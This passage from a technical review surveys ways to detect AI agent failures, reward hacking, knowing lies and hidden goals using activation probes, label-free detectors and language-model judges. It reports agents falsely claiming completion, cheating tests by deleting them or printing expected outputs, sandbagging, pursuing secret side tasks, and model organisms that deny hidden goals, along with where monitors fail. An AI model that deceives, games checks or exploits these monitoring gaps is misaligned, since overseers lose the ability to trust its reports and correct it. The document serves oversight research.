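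Many failed runs contain a visible clue, such as an error message from a tool. In a separate pool of 73 failures and 62 successes without any tool errors, the detector's AUROC was 0.624 (95% confidence interval 0.523 to 0.720), so it is only modestly better than chance on failures with no visible clue.

Text similarity has a different weakness. Its performance depends on which model writes the customer's messages. It scored 0.805 in a smaller test where GPT-4o played the customer, but only 0.547 when an open model did. With the same change, the activation detector's score rose from 0.781 to 0.810.

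The language-model judge, Mistral Small 24B, read each full transcript and classified 99% of the runs as failures. The researchers then ranked the runs by the probability it assigned to failure, but the ranking separated failures from successes no better than chance. Some tasks require no change to the database, so a successful run can end with the same polite hand-off as a failed one. The task would be easier for a judge that could inspect the database.

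Better judges and prompts don't seem to solve the problem. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied agents that claim to have finished when they haven't. On an updated version of the same customer-service benchmark, these false claims made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the shop tasks. None of 25 combinations of judge and prompt detected them with an AUROC above 0.65, and neither did judges that also had the full task specification. The judges tended to believe confident closing messages.

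A simple classifier of words and word pairs, trained on labelled runs, reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. Advani labelled the false claims partly by their wording, which could have made them artificially easy to detect, but hiding the 30 most important of these words from the classifier changed its AUROC by only 0.001 in a separate check. On a second benchmark, where the labels did not depend on wording, a classifier that read only the agent's sequence of actions reached 0.95, compared with 0.54 for the best judge. The transcripts therefore contained useful evidence that the judges missed without training on labels.

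The position of a step can mislead an evaluation just as the length of a run can. Besides detecting failures, engineers want to know at which step a run went wrong. In one set of SILENT-Bench runs, always naming the last step was right for 88% of airline failures and 96% of shop failures, while naming the step with the most unusual activations was right for 53% and 12%.

The rule does well because of how the researchers wrote the labels. An omission has no step that ruins the task, so they labelled the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. On 38 failures where the replay confirmed a real turning point, the best position-based rule was right 44% of the time, about as often as random guessing. A judge's accuracy on the airline runs rose from 41% to 85% once its prompt explained the labelling convention, so much of its apparent error had come from using a different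 definition.

### What labels added in a small pool

To see what labels would add, Naagarajan and Streif trained a supervised probe on 144 failures and 21 successes. The probe was a logistic regression on the activations, averaged over each run's steps. Its AUROC was 0.793, compared with 0.842 for the label-free detector. They concluded that working without failure labels caused no measurable loss in performance.

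These two figures are not comparable, though. The label-free detector scored the 21 successes against a reference that included them, which makes them look more normal than new successes would. The researchers tested the probe only on runs left out of its training. When they left each success out of the label-free detector's reference, the detector's AUROC was 0.781. The probe's result varied by about 0.03 between repetitions, so the two methods were roughly equal.

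Labels for 144 failures helped surprisingly little. The probe had 4,096 weights, which were fitted to 165 runs. With that many weights, a probe can almost always separate 165 training examples perfectly, even if their labels are random, so a perfect fit is weak evidence that the probe will work on new runs.

In the idealised space used earlier, with a shift of 3 standard deviations, a difference-of-means probe that estimates the direction from 144 failures and 21 successes has an AUROC of only about 0.66. Most of the error comes from the smaller class. The variance of the estimated direction is proportional to

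1/144 + 1/21,

and the 21 successes contribute 87% of this sum. Unlimited extra failures would raise the AUROC only to 0.67, whereas raising the number of successes to 1,000 would bring it to about 0.84.

The label-free detector estimates a mean and a spread for each activation separately, so it doesn't need a chosen direction. The errors in these estimates partly average out across the 4,096 terms of the distance. This method would barely detect a shift along a single direction, but the signal here seems to be spread over many. Naagarajan and Streif used the same kind of dictionary as a sparse autoencoder to look for individual features that mark failure. On the customer-service runs, the best feature had an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.80 for the full distance.

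With more labels, the probe could well outperform the label-free detector, as the researchers acknowledge. On harmful text, where Chen and colleagues had hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, the probe beat the label-free detectors on all six models. The probe in the agent test was also at a disadvantage because it averaged the activations over the whole run, which can dilute a single unusual step, while the label-free detector looked for such a step.

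### Which failures stand out

A distance detector works well on omissions because an agent about to abandon a task is in a situation that successful runs rarely contain. A confident wrong answer is harder to detect, since the model may produce it in much the same way as a right one. Naagarajan and Streif applied the method to school maths problems, where the silent failures are wrong answers, and got AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.81 across four models.

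Some omissions were also easier to detect than others. Under the more generous scoring that gave 0.842, the detector's AUROC in the small pool was 0.90 on failures where the agent had tried to change the database and 0.76 on those where it had not. Most of the attempted changes had left the task achievable. In one run, the agent tried to exchange an order using an invented order number, received an error, and soon gave up. The agent's text looked like a normal request, but its activations were very unusual. By contrast, when an agent hands the customer over in its first step, the detector has only one step to measure.

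False alarms limit how a company can use such a monitor. At a false-positive rate of 10%, a monitor combining activation distance, tool errors and text similarity caught 63% of failures. If 1% of 10,000 runs fail, the monitor flags 63 of the 100 failures and 990 successful runs, so only about 6% of the flagged runs are failures. If 5% of runs fail, that share rises to about 25%.

That is too low for automatic action, such as cancelling or repeating every flagged run. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the scores to rank runs for human review. In the example with 100 failures, a reviewer would find one failure in about every 17 flagged runs, compared with one in every 100 runs picked at random. The reviewer would have to check the database, because the transcript may look fine.

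### Agents that cheat the test

In reward hacking, an agent appears to succeed by exploiting a flaw in the automatic check on its work. A coding agent might delete the test that its program fails. This undermines the label-free method, because the check that should identify trusted successes also passes runs in which the agent cheated.

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly silent failures can contaminate a reference set. The researchers collected 173,561 runs in which Qwen3 8B tried to solve programming problems. In one setting, the agent could not edit the tests, but its instructions allowed it to recognise the test inputs and print the expected outputs. The agent cheated in about 40% of the runs that passed. This rate was partly due to the instructions, since cheating fell from 22% of all runs to 0.9% when the researchers removed the permission.

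The detector is fully supervised. GPT-5.4 labelled most of the runs based on the problem, the tests, the final files and the results, and a rule labelled the rest as honest. A human reviewer agreed with 97% of a sample of 305 labels. The simplest effective version of the detector scores each token using activations from two layers, then averages the eight highest scores.

This version had an AUROC of 0.987 at separating cheating from honest attempts at the same problem, and caught 92% of cheats at a false-positive rate of 1%. A classifier that used 22 simple features of the final files, and no activations, had an AUROC of 0.985. Combining the two raised the catch rate to 99%. Unlike the final files, the activations are available before the agent finishes. The AUROC was already 0.949 when the agent had written three-quarters of its last turn.

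What was labelled mattered more than the number of labels. Jiang and colleagues compared labelling all attempts to cheat with labelling only the successful ones, meaning those that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden set. The table shows how well one kind of activation detector recognised attempts after training on each set of labels, in the setting where the agent could edit the tests.

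| Labelled as cheating | Cheating examples in training | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 11,003 | 0.983 |
| Attempts, reduced sample | 294 | 0.941 |
| Successful cheats only | 294 | 0.435 |

If only successful cheats are labelled as cheating, failed attempts to cheat count as honest during training. A detector trained this way still distinguished runs that passed by cheating from runs that passed honestly, with an AUROC of 0.851, but it performed at chance on runs that failed the visible tests.

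Mistakes in the labels can reverse a detector's ranking. The researchers' first round of labelling skipped very short solutions and counted them as honest, so it missed thousands of runs in which the agent had deleted all or most of the test file's contents without offering a solution. Two detectors trained on these labels ranked such runs as less suspicious than honest failures, with AUROCs of 0.16 and 0.20. A label-free detector can't learn this mistake, though cheats in its reference set cause a related problem.

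A general-purpose judge is not a reliable substitute for these labels. In a small test in *BenchShield* (2026), a language model read the task, transcript and official result of 40 runs and was asked which involved reward hacking. It was right 36.4% of the time, missing 65% of the hacks and wrongly flagging 62.5% of the other runs.

Labelling can take less work if the labels describe the model instead of each answer. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions. They trained a classifier to tell which copy had produced a given set of activations, so nobody had to judge individual answers for training. They tested it on copies trained on mixtures of the two kinds of data and scored it against GPT-4o's labels for the answers.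 Its F1 score, which combines precision and catch rate on a scale from 0 to 1, was between 0.76 and 0.95. But Zolfaghari's experiments showed that probes can separate almost any two fine-tuned copies, so the classifier may partly be detecting the training data's style.

Another option is to group the answers first and then label the groups. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) calculate how a small set of added weights would have to change to make the model's written reasoning more probable. Answers produced in similar ways should require similar changes. An algorithm uses these changes to sort the answers into two groups, and an expert inspects 16 examples from each to decide which group contains the hacks. The experiments used a strong language model in place of the expert.

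On logic questions where the model could score by guessing, this method reached an F1 of about 0.80, compared with about 0.60 and 0.40 for two methods that need no inspection. Performance fell when more than 90% of the answers were hacks, because the algorithm tends to form groups of similar size. For the same reason, it would probably also perform worse when hacks are rare.

Distance from normal can also reveal reward hacking if it is measured in a space that labels have shaped. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compare a model's answers with those it gave before reinforcement learning. They flag an answer if its Mahalanobis distance from the earlier ones would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. This test needs no examples of hacking, but they measure the distance inside a reward model that they trained on people's choices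 between pairs of answers, and trained to discard information unrelated to those choices. An earlier version of the work, *InfoRM* (2024), found that outliers in a standard reward model were not necessarily hacks.

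## Lies and hidden goals

An agent that cheats on a test usually leaves evidence in its files, but a lie may leave none, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compares two model organisms that both deny having a hidden goal of steering customers towards Bird Labs, a fictional company that rents out computer chips. One has no such goal, so its denial is honest, but the researchers trained the other to promote Bird Labs and hide the fact, so its denial is a lie.

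When a model routinely denies having a hidden goal, a confession would be the anomaly, so measuring how unusual a denial is won't show whether it is a lie. Lies can also be common in a model's ordinary output. When Hollinsworth and colleagues put 90 politically sensitive questions to the Chinese model Kimi K3, a language-model judge graded 69% of its answers as deceptive. A label-free detector fitted to those answers would treat deception as normal. Its builders could fit it to honest answers alone, but they would first have to identify the lies.

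### Knowing falsehoods

The word "deception" usually implies an intention to mislead, which is hard to establish in a model. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid the problem by looking for knowing falsehoods, statements that a model makes while believing them to be false. In their definition, a response from model M contains a knowing falsehood if it asserts at least one statement s for which

Bel_M(not s | C),

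meaning that M believes s to be false in the context C. The context is everything before the response, including any hidden reasoning. An honest mistake doesn't count, and neither does a misleading statement that is literally true. A true statement does count if the model believes it to be false.

Nobody can observe a belief directly, so the definition accepts any of three kinds of evidence:

1. *Context.* The conversation itself establishes the fact, for example in a tool's output.
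2. *Neutral questioning.* The model gives one answer when nothing pushes it either way, and contradicts that answer under pressure.
3. *Training.* The model could not have done well on its training data without taking the fact to be true.

The researchers call a lie contextual if the evidence is in the conversation, so a reader can identify it from the transcript alone. In one example, a customer asks whether an account is in good standing. The lookup tool reports a block for a fraud review, but the assistant tells the customer that all is well. Other lies, such as the denial about Bird Labs, are introspective, which means that labelling them requires knowledge of the particular model.

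Contextual lies are much easier to collect. Their labels are correct for any competent model, so researchers can use one dataset to train probes for many models. False statements about well-known facts are nearly as convenient, because any competent model will have learned those facts.

### A search for truth without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) tried to do without labels altogether. Its method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It works as follows:

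1. *Build contrast pairs.* For each yes-or-no question, write one text that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No".
2. *Remove the obvious difference.* Record the activations for both texts, and subtract the average of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text and the average of all the "No" texts from each "No" text. Otherwise a probe could simply detect which word the text contains.
3. *Train a probe.* The probe gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average over all pairs of

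[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second is needed because a probe that always answered 0.5 would also make the first term zero. The second term gives that probe a loss of 0.25. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and one that gives 1 and 0 has a loss of zero.

However, the loss doesn't depend on the right answer. If each question comes with a user's opinion about it, a probe that detects whether an answer agrees with the user will give 1 to one text of every pair and 0 to the other, so its loss is also zero, even if the user is always wrong. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) objects more generally that the method finds whatever feature is most prominent in the activations, which may not be the model's knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*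 (2024) explains that the subtraction in step 2 removes the most prominent difference, between the "Yes" and "No" wording, and that the method then relies on the next most prominent difference being truth.

The method's weak results on the quirky models, where probes with truth labels did much better, fit this objection.

### Probes that learn one kind of lie

Labels specify which difference a probe should learn, but only within its training examples. The best-known lie detector trained on labels comes from *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes*, by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues. They gave a model instructions to be honest or to deceive, followed each with the same factual statements, and trained a linear probe to distinguish the two sets of activations. They set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary replies.

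They reported catching at least 96% of deceptive replies at that threshold. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?* and found a discrepancy in the published code that sets the threshold. Correcting it reduced the catch rate to 73.2%.

Probes of this kind do worse on other kinds of lie. Liars' Bench (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that varies why a model lies and what it lies about. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested several probes on four of the benchmark's settings with Mistral Small 3.1 24B. The table shows AUROCs for a logistic regression at an early and a later layer. The last column is for a probe trained on half of the same setting and tested on the other half. That probe uses activations from a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive.

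| What the model lies about | Early layer | Later layer | Trained on the same setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is, for example human or AI | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows a hazardous answer | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

An AUROC of 0.13 means that the probe ranked the lie as more honest than the truthful answer in about 87% of pairs. This may be because the truthful answers in this setting admit to dangerous knowledge, which may resemble misbehaviour more than a polite denial does. A more flexible probe with quadratic terms did no better, averaging 0.42 across the settings and layers, compared with 0.47 for the logistic regression.

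The last column shows that the activations do distinguish lies from honest answers. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, studied why a probe misses this signal. They trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B using role-played deception, then tested them on two sets about insider trading and one about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The AUROCs were 0.71 and 0.87 on the insider trading sets and 0.61 on the sandbagging set, whereas probes trained on the test sets themselves reached 0.87 to 0.95.

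Yoo and Skapars then limited the role-play probe to a few principal components of its own training data. With 8 to 15 well-chosen components, it did almost as well as the probes trained on the harder test sets. Its score rose from 0.71 to 0.93 on the insider-trading set, and it reached 0.83 on sandbagging. The role-play data therefore contained a direction that carries over to other lies, but the ordinary probe gave more weight to features specific to role-play.

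Choosing those components took labelled examples from the test sets. Yoo and Skapars also chose components without labelled examples, by having a language model read descriptions of them and pick 19 that seemed likely to generalise. This raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.88 on the insider-trading set, but only from 0.61 to 0.66 on sandbagging.

### Whether the labels are right

The test sets may be part of the problem. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief to achieve something.

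The study of animals distinguishes deception that depends on what the deceiver expects others to believe from deception that doesn't. A stick insect deceives predators through the shape of its body. A dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before, without any idea of what its owner will believe. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. A model fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever a certain name appears is probably more like the dog than the poker player. To find out, researchers have to change the situation and see whether the model's behaviour follows the listener's beliefs, which they rarely do for every example in a dataset.

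Another doubt is that a model may treat a prompt as fictional role-play and not be trying to deceive anyone. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that all was well, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to write prompts like those in MASK, it often named an AI safety researcher.

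A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. If the plain statement changed Gemini's belief about itself, then "I am Qwen" was an honest answer, and a benchmark that labelled it a lie would penalise a detector for correctly classifying it as honest.

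Targeting statements that a model knows are false removes the need to prove intent, but Smith and colleagues point out that similar problems arise. A model may produce a falsehood without drawing on what it knows, and a prompt may still have changed what it believes. It is also unclear whether a fictional character's words count as the model's assertions. Labels based on a model's written reasoning are more reliable, since a written intention to lie leaves little doubt. But this method labels a lie as honest whenever the model doesn't write down its intention, so these labels can't show whether a detector catches such lies.

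Cooney and colleagues tried to build a test that meets these objections. They surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and, for most of the models, found limited evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said. They then trained 13 of their own, based on two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. The models in one group secretly assume that the user is a woman. When asked for a French translation of a sentence about a trip to the bakery, they use feminine forms, but when asked directly, they deny knowing the user's gender.

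The researchers kept only lies where the model's reasoning showed the hidden belief, and checked some of the models on unfamiliar tasks. On those tasks, the gender models acted on their belief 60% of the time when built on the older base model and 78% when built on the newer one. An earlier model organism meant to assume users were female assumed they were male 23% of the time.

The table compares three detectors on lies that a prompt asked for and on these trained lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the catch rate and the share of honest answers the detector lets through, so guessing scores 0.5. All figures are medians.

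| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the question "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| The model's answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The probes still ranked lies above honest answers to some extent, but a threshold set on ordinary text separated the two poorly on the new questions. A language model that read each transcript, including the reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This figure overstates the model's ability to detect lies, because Cooney and colleagues had selected lies that could be identified from the reasoning.

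The detectors seem to have failed for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt to produce the gender behaviour, the first and third detectors still did badly, so they probably can't detect that kind of lie. The "did you lie?" probe did well on the prompted version (0.85), so the fine-tuning seems to have caused its drop.

Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that even a careful test of this sort can only include lies that researchers can already detect in some setting, because proving that a model holds a secret belief is itself a form of lie detection.

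### 163,016 labelled transcripts

Hollinsworth and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation FAR.AI, suspected that earlier probes had been trained on too few lies. They assembled the dataset FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), with 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. The lies are contextual, or concern facts that any competent model can state correctly.

Nineteen of the families start from existing collections of conversations or from generated ones, and most of their transcripts come from four steps:

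1. *Take a conversation.* It ends with an answer that is either honest or deceptive, such as a correct or incorrect summary of a document.
2. *Add a question.* About half of the questions are fixed, such as whether the assistant responded truthfully just now. A language model wrote the rest for the particular conversation.
3. *Add an answer.* A language model usually writes it under a hidden instruction to be honest or to lie, which the researchers then delete. A third of the answers are fixed phrases.
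4. *Check the label.* Language-model judges read the result, and the researchers discard it if the judges disagree with the intended label.

In 39,250 transcripts, the final answer is a stock phrase such as "Yes, I was being straight with you", which is honest after a correct answer and a lie after a false one. Only the earlier conversation determines the label, so a probe can't rely on the wording of the final answer.

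In five other families, models lie with less direct instruction, while playing games such as Werewolf, negotiating, giving in to social pressure or continuing in the voice of a dishonest character. Four more families cover special cases, including false reports of what a tool returned and conversations of up to 190,000 tokens.

The researchers generated 455,899 candidate transcripts. A stricter filter then kept a transcript only if four inexpensive language models all agreed with its label, which left 208,145. Finally, the researchers balanced the labels and removed transcripts until neither answer length nor message count predicted the label. Exactly half of the final transcripts contain a falsehood.

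To estimate the remaining errors, they had a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, judge random samples against a written rubric. It disagreed with about 0.74% of the labels, compared with an informal estimate of 6% before the filter. This check measures agreement between language models, so it would miss any mistakes the models share. The doubts Smith and colleagues raised also apply to some of the material, since two of the largest families come from MASK and from a Liars' Bench setting in which a model gives wrong answers to avoid helping a would-be attacker.

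The data are also narrower than the number of families suggests. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 27B wrote 47% of the final answers, and only 5.5% of the transcripts include any reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues almost always probe a model while it reads another model's lies rather than while it lies itself.

### Four probes

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained four probes on these labels, all using activations from six layers spread between 30% and 90% of the model's depth:

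- The *linear ensemble* fits a logistic regression to each layer at the last token and averages the results.
- The *MLP ensemble* does the same with a small neural network in place of each regression.
- *EFC* (early-fusion covariance) joins the six layers at each token of the last question and answer and compresses them to 64 numbers. It then uses the average of these numbers across the tokens and the way they vary together.
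- The *axial probe* is a small transformer that combines information across the same tokens and then across layers.

For the largest Qwen model tested, with 397 billion parameters, the linear ensemble has about 25,000 weights and the axial probe about 7.3 million. On held-out FIBS transcripts, the linear probes averaged an AUROC of 0.925, while the axial probe reached 0.998.

To score a conversation, the researchers add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and supply the answer themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No". The score is the difference

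f(transcript + false answer) − f(transcript + true answer),

where "false answer" means the one that would be a lie if the model had deceived the user, and f is the probe's output. Taking the difference cancels anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally.

### Agents with a secret task

A lie detector can also monitor actions if it is used with a suitable question. SHADE-Arena is a benchmark in which an agent works on an ordinary task, such as paying bills, and in some runs also has instructions to carry out a secret one. Hollinsworth and colleagues added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" after each step. "No" is a lie if the agent has started on the secret task.

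The test covered 14 scenarios, each with 25 honest runs and 25 runs with a secret task. A language model identified the first step that served the secret task, and that step and all later ones counted as bad. The best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. On a second benchmark, BashArena, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%. Commercial models did worse as monitors because their providers blocked some of the requests.

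As with harmful requests, the difference in AUROC is small, but the difference at a usable threshold is larger. At a 1% false-positive rate on the largest Qwen model, EFC flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the bad steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3. The probes also cost far less to run.

The comparison does favour the probes in one way. The secret instructions are in the agent's system prompt, which affects the activations that the probes read, while the text monitors never see that prompt. But recognising the prompt would not be enough, because the agent has the same prompt before it starts on the secret task, and those earlier steps count as good. On the largest Qwen model, they make up about 35% of the good steps. A detector that recognised the prompt and nothing else would rank bad steps above all the steps from honest runs, and would do no better than chance against the rest,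 so its AUROC would be

0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.83.

The probes were therefore detecting more than the prompt. But an agent that developed a secret aim on its own would have no such prompt, and the experiment doesn't show how strong the signal would be in that case.

A 1% false-positive rate per step can also produce false alarms in many honest runs. Honest runs of the largest Qwen model averaged about 31 steps on SHADE-Arena and 78 on BashArena. If false alarms occurred independently, about 27% and 54% of these runs would have at least one. False alarms probably cluster in certain runs, which would lower these shares. Still, Hollinsworth and colleagues also identify false positives as an obstacle to real use.

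The researchers trained the probes on between 3,000 and 153,000 FIBS transcripts for three large models, and accuracy on SHADE-Arena was still rising at the top of this range. Between 39,000 transcripts and the full set, the average AUROC rose in all 12 combinations of probe and model, clearly so in nine. Most of the gains were at most 0.01, but a small gain matters when little error remains. The axial probe on Kimi K3 gained 0.026 and ended at about 0.98, which cut its ranking errors roughly in half.

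Variety helped less than the failure of narrow probes to transfer would suggest. With the number of transcripts held fixed, drawing them from more families made a clear difference mainly at 6,000 transcripts, and mostly when compared with using a single family. At 39,000, using all 28 families instead of 14 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005. The families may overlap more than their sources suggest, because the same procedure added the follow-up question and answer in most of them.

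Every probe also did much worse on the smallest model in each family than on the larger ones. This fits Cooney and colleagues' finding, across 31 models, that lie detectors worked better on more capable models when the lies were prompted.

### Lies that the transcript doesn't show

The agents' actions were visible, so a text monitor could potentially match the probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested the probes on introspective lies, where the transcript doesn't contain evidence of the lie.

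In one test, they first checked that a model gave the same answer to a multiple-choice question ten times out of ten, then used a supposed answer key to push it towards another answer. Smith and colleagues' objection about changed beliefs applies here, because a model that trusts the key may sincerely change its mind. To avoid this problem, they used a follow-up question about whether the model would have given the same answer without the key. If the model switched answers, "yes" is false whatever it now believes about the subject. On Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the axial probe was nearly perfect.

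In the test with politically sensitive questions, all four probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. But the test used only clear cases, which were answers that the judge rated as over 90% or under 10% likely to be deceptive. This excluded between 81% and 92% of each model's answers.

Hidden goals are closest to what an auditor would want to find. The researchers asked seven of Cooney and colleagues' model organisms and the Bird Labs model about their own goals and about goals they didn't have. For each model organism, they trained the probe on that model's activations from FIBS transcripts alone, so the training data included no labelled lies about hidden goals.

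The table compares the axial probe with a baseline, the model's *self-report*. The model is asked "Did you respond truthfully?", and the score is how much more probable it makes "No" than "Yes". This baseline uses no probe or labelled examples. The last two columns give the share of lies caught at a 2% false-positive rate.

| Hidden behaviour | AUROC, probe | AUROC, self-report | Caught, probe | Caught, self-report |
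|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |
| Avoids requests that harm animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
| Assumes the user is male | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
| Assumes the user is female | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
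| Fails maths questions in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |

The probe scored between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight. But the median AUROC was 90.8% for the probe and 91.3% for the self-report. Both typically caught about 40% of the lies at the stricter threshold. For these models, the 163,016 labelled transcripts gave no overall advantage over asking the model and reading its probabilities.

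Self-report still isn't a general substitute for a probe. On the agent benchmarks, the best probe for each large model caught more bad steps than self-report did. Asking the model also failed completely on Anthropic's sleeper agents, where the defection probe worked almost perfectly. Self-report relies on the model's own output probabilities, which a developer or an attacker can train directly.

Cooney and colleagues had found probes much less useful on the same seven models. Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the comparison using honest answers to the kind of control question Cooney and colleagues had asked, such as whether the model knows the user's age. The earlier "did you lie?" probe had a median AUROC of 0.75, and the axial probe had 0.94. Single-layer linear probes trained on FIBS scored between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer, so combining layers and tokens accounts for roughly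 half or more of the improvement. The two groups' tests also differed in their questions and in one of the base models, and nobody has separated the effects of these differences from the effect of the training data. Both groups kept only lies where the model's reasoning revealed the goal, so neither result covers a model that never states its goal in its reasoning.

The model that fails maths questions on purpose was the hardest case. Hollinsworth and colleagues think it may not hold the belief while denying it. Its reasoning tends to mention that it *is trained* to underperform, while the gender models reason that they *know* the user's gender. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the researchers put an example of the model failing a maths question earlier in the conversation. This suggests the probe can detect the lie once the context brings up the behaviour, but an auditor who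 could supply such an example would already have found the behaviour.

The probe also missed nearly all of the Bird Labs model's denials of its goal to free customers. The model promotes the company only when the system prompt marks the user as an enterprise customer. The researchers trained it to stay close to the original model for free customers, and it never recommended Bird Labs to them in 159 test questions about chips. It denies the goal to both groups, but the probe caught 94% of the denials to enterprise customers and only 2% of those to free customers, which is no more than its false-positive rate.

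Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona for free customers, and that this persona might in some sense believe it has no hidden goal. If so, the denial isn't a lie and the probe is right not to flag it. But an auditor who questioned the model only as a free customer would miss the goal, however accurate the probe was. The auditor would have to question the persona that has the goal, which may be as hard as guessing a backdoor's trigger if the auditor doesn't know what brings that persona out.

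## What labels cost

Language models wrote and labelled most of the 163,016 transcripts that Hollinsworth and colleagues used for their lie detectors, because nobody has a comparable collection of real lies. Builders of other supervised probes face the same shortage of real examples. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes a full procedure for generating the missing examples. Its monitor flags high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical advice, in which a model's output could have serious consequences.

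### Training data from a language model

When the researchers simply asked GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, the results relied too much on a few telltale words. They therefore split the work into steps:

1. *Define the concept.* A conversation is high-stakes if the context indicates that the model's actions or outputs could do substantial harm or good in the real world.
2. *Generate situations in pairs.* GPT-4o wrote a high-stakes and a low-stakes situation about the same subject and the same kind of people. In one pair, a teacher and her students either discover that a chemical plant is polluting the sea or lose interest in the school's compost bin.
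3. *Generate messages.* For each situation, GPT-4o wrote a message that somebody in it might send. The two messages in a pair had to be as similar as possible, while the language, length, tone and style varied from pair to pair.
4. *Filter the labels.* GPT-4o rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, along with its own confidence. The researchers discarded messages with a rating between 4 and 7 or a confidence below 8. They also removed messages containing words that gave the label away, such as "trivial".
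5. *Train the probe.* About 8,000 messages remained. The probe reads the activations of Llama 3.3 70B at one layer while the model processes them.
6. *Test on other data.* The researchers used six existing collections, five of them natural text, including chatbot conversations, medical records and social media posts.

Generating the messages took about three hours. The probe's average AUROC on the six collections was about 0.92. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that their probe is not accurate enough to use alone and is better suited to choosing cases for a slower monitor.

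GPT-4o also labelled the test data, so a probe could score well by learning GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes. To check the labels, the researchers rated 20 cases from each collection themselves. Two people agreed on whether a case was high-stakes 78% of the time, and a person agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time. GPT-4o's labels were therefore about as good as another person's, but the concept is vague enough that people often disagree about it. The test also left out cases that GPT-4o classed as ambiguous. A live monitor would probably do worse because it has to score those too.

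Some of the telltale words still affected the probe. It flagged a harmless question from someone who had collected a food delivery through an emergency exit, and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted the word "emergency".

### How many examples a probe needs

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) measured how a probe's performance grows with the number of generated examples. The study covers three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. The 6,462 test conversations fall into 14 kinds, with four for high stakes, four for harmful replies and six for instructions. Each instruction kind represents a different failure, such as refusing for no good reason or contradicting a document the user supplied.

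Four language models wrote the training examples, and Checkervarty trained probes on between 10 and 590 of them. When the prompts described the kinds of conversation in the test, probes for high stakes stopped noticeably improving at 110 to 170 examples, and probes for harmful replies at 110 to 350. Probes for instructions needed at least 350, and those trained on examples from two of the four models were still improving at 590.

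To compare the learning curves, Checkervarty fitted each one with the formula

AUROC(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k)),

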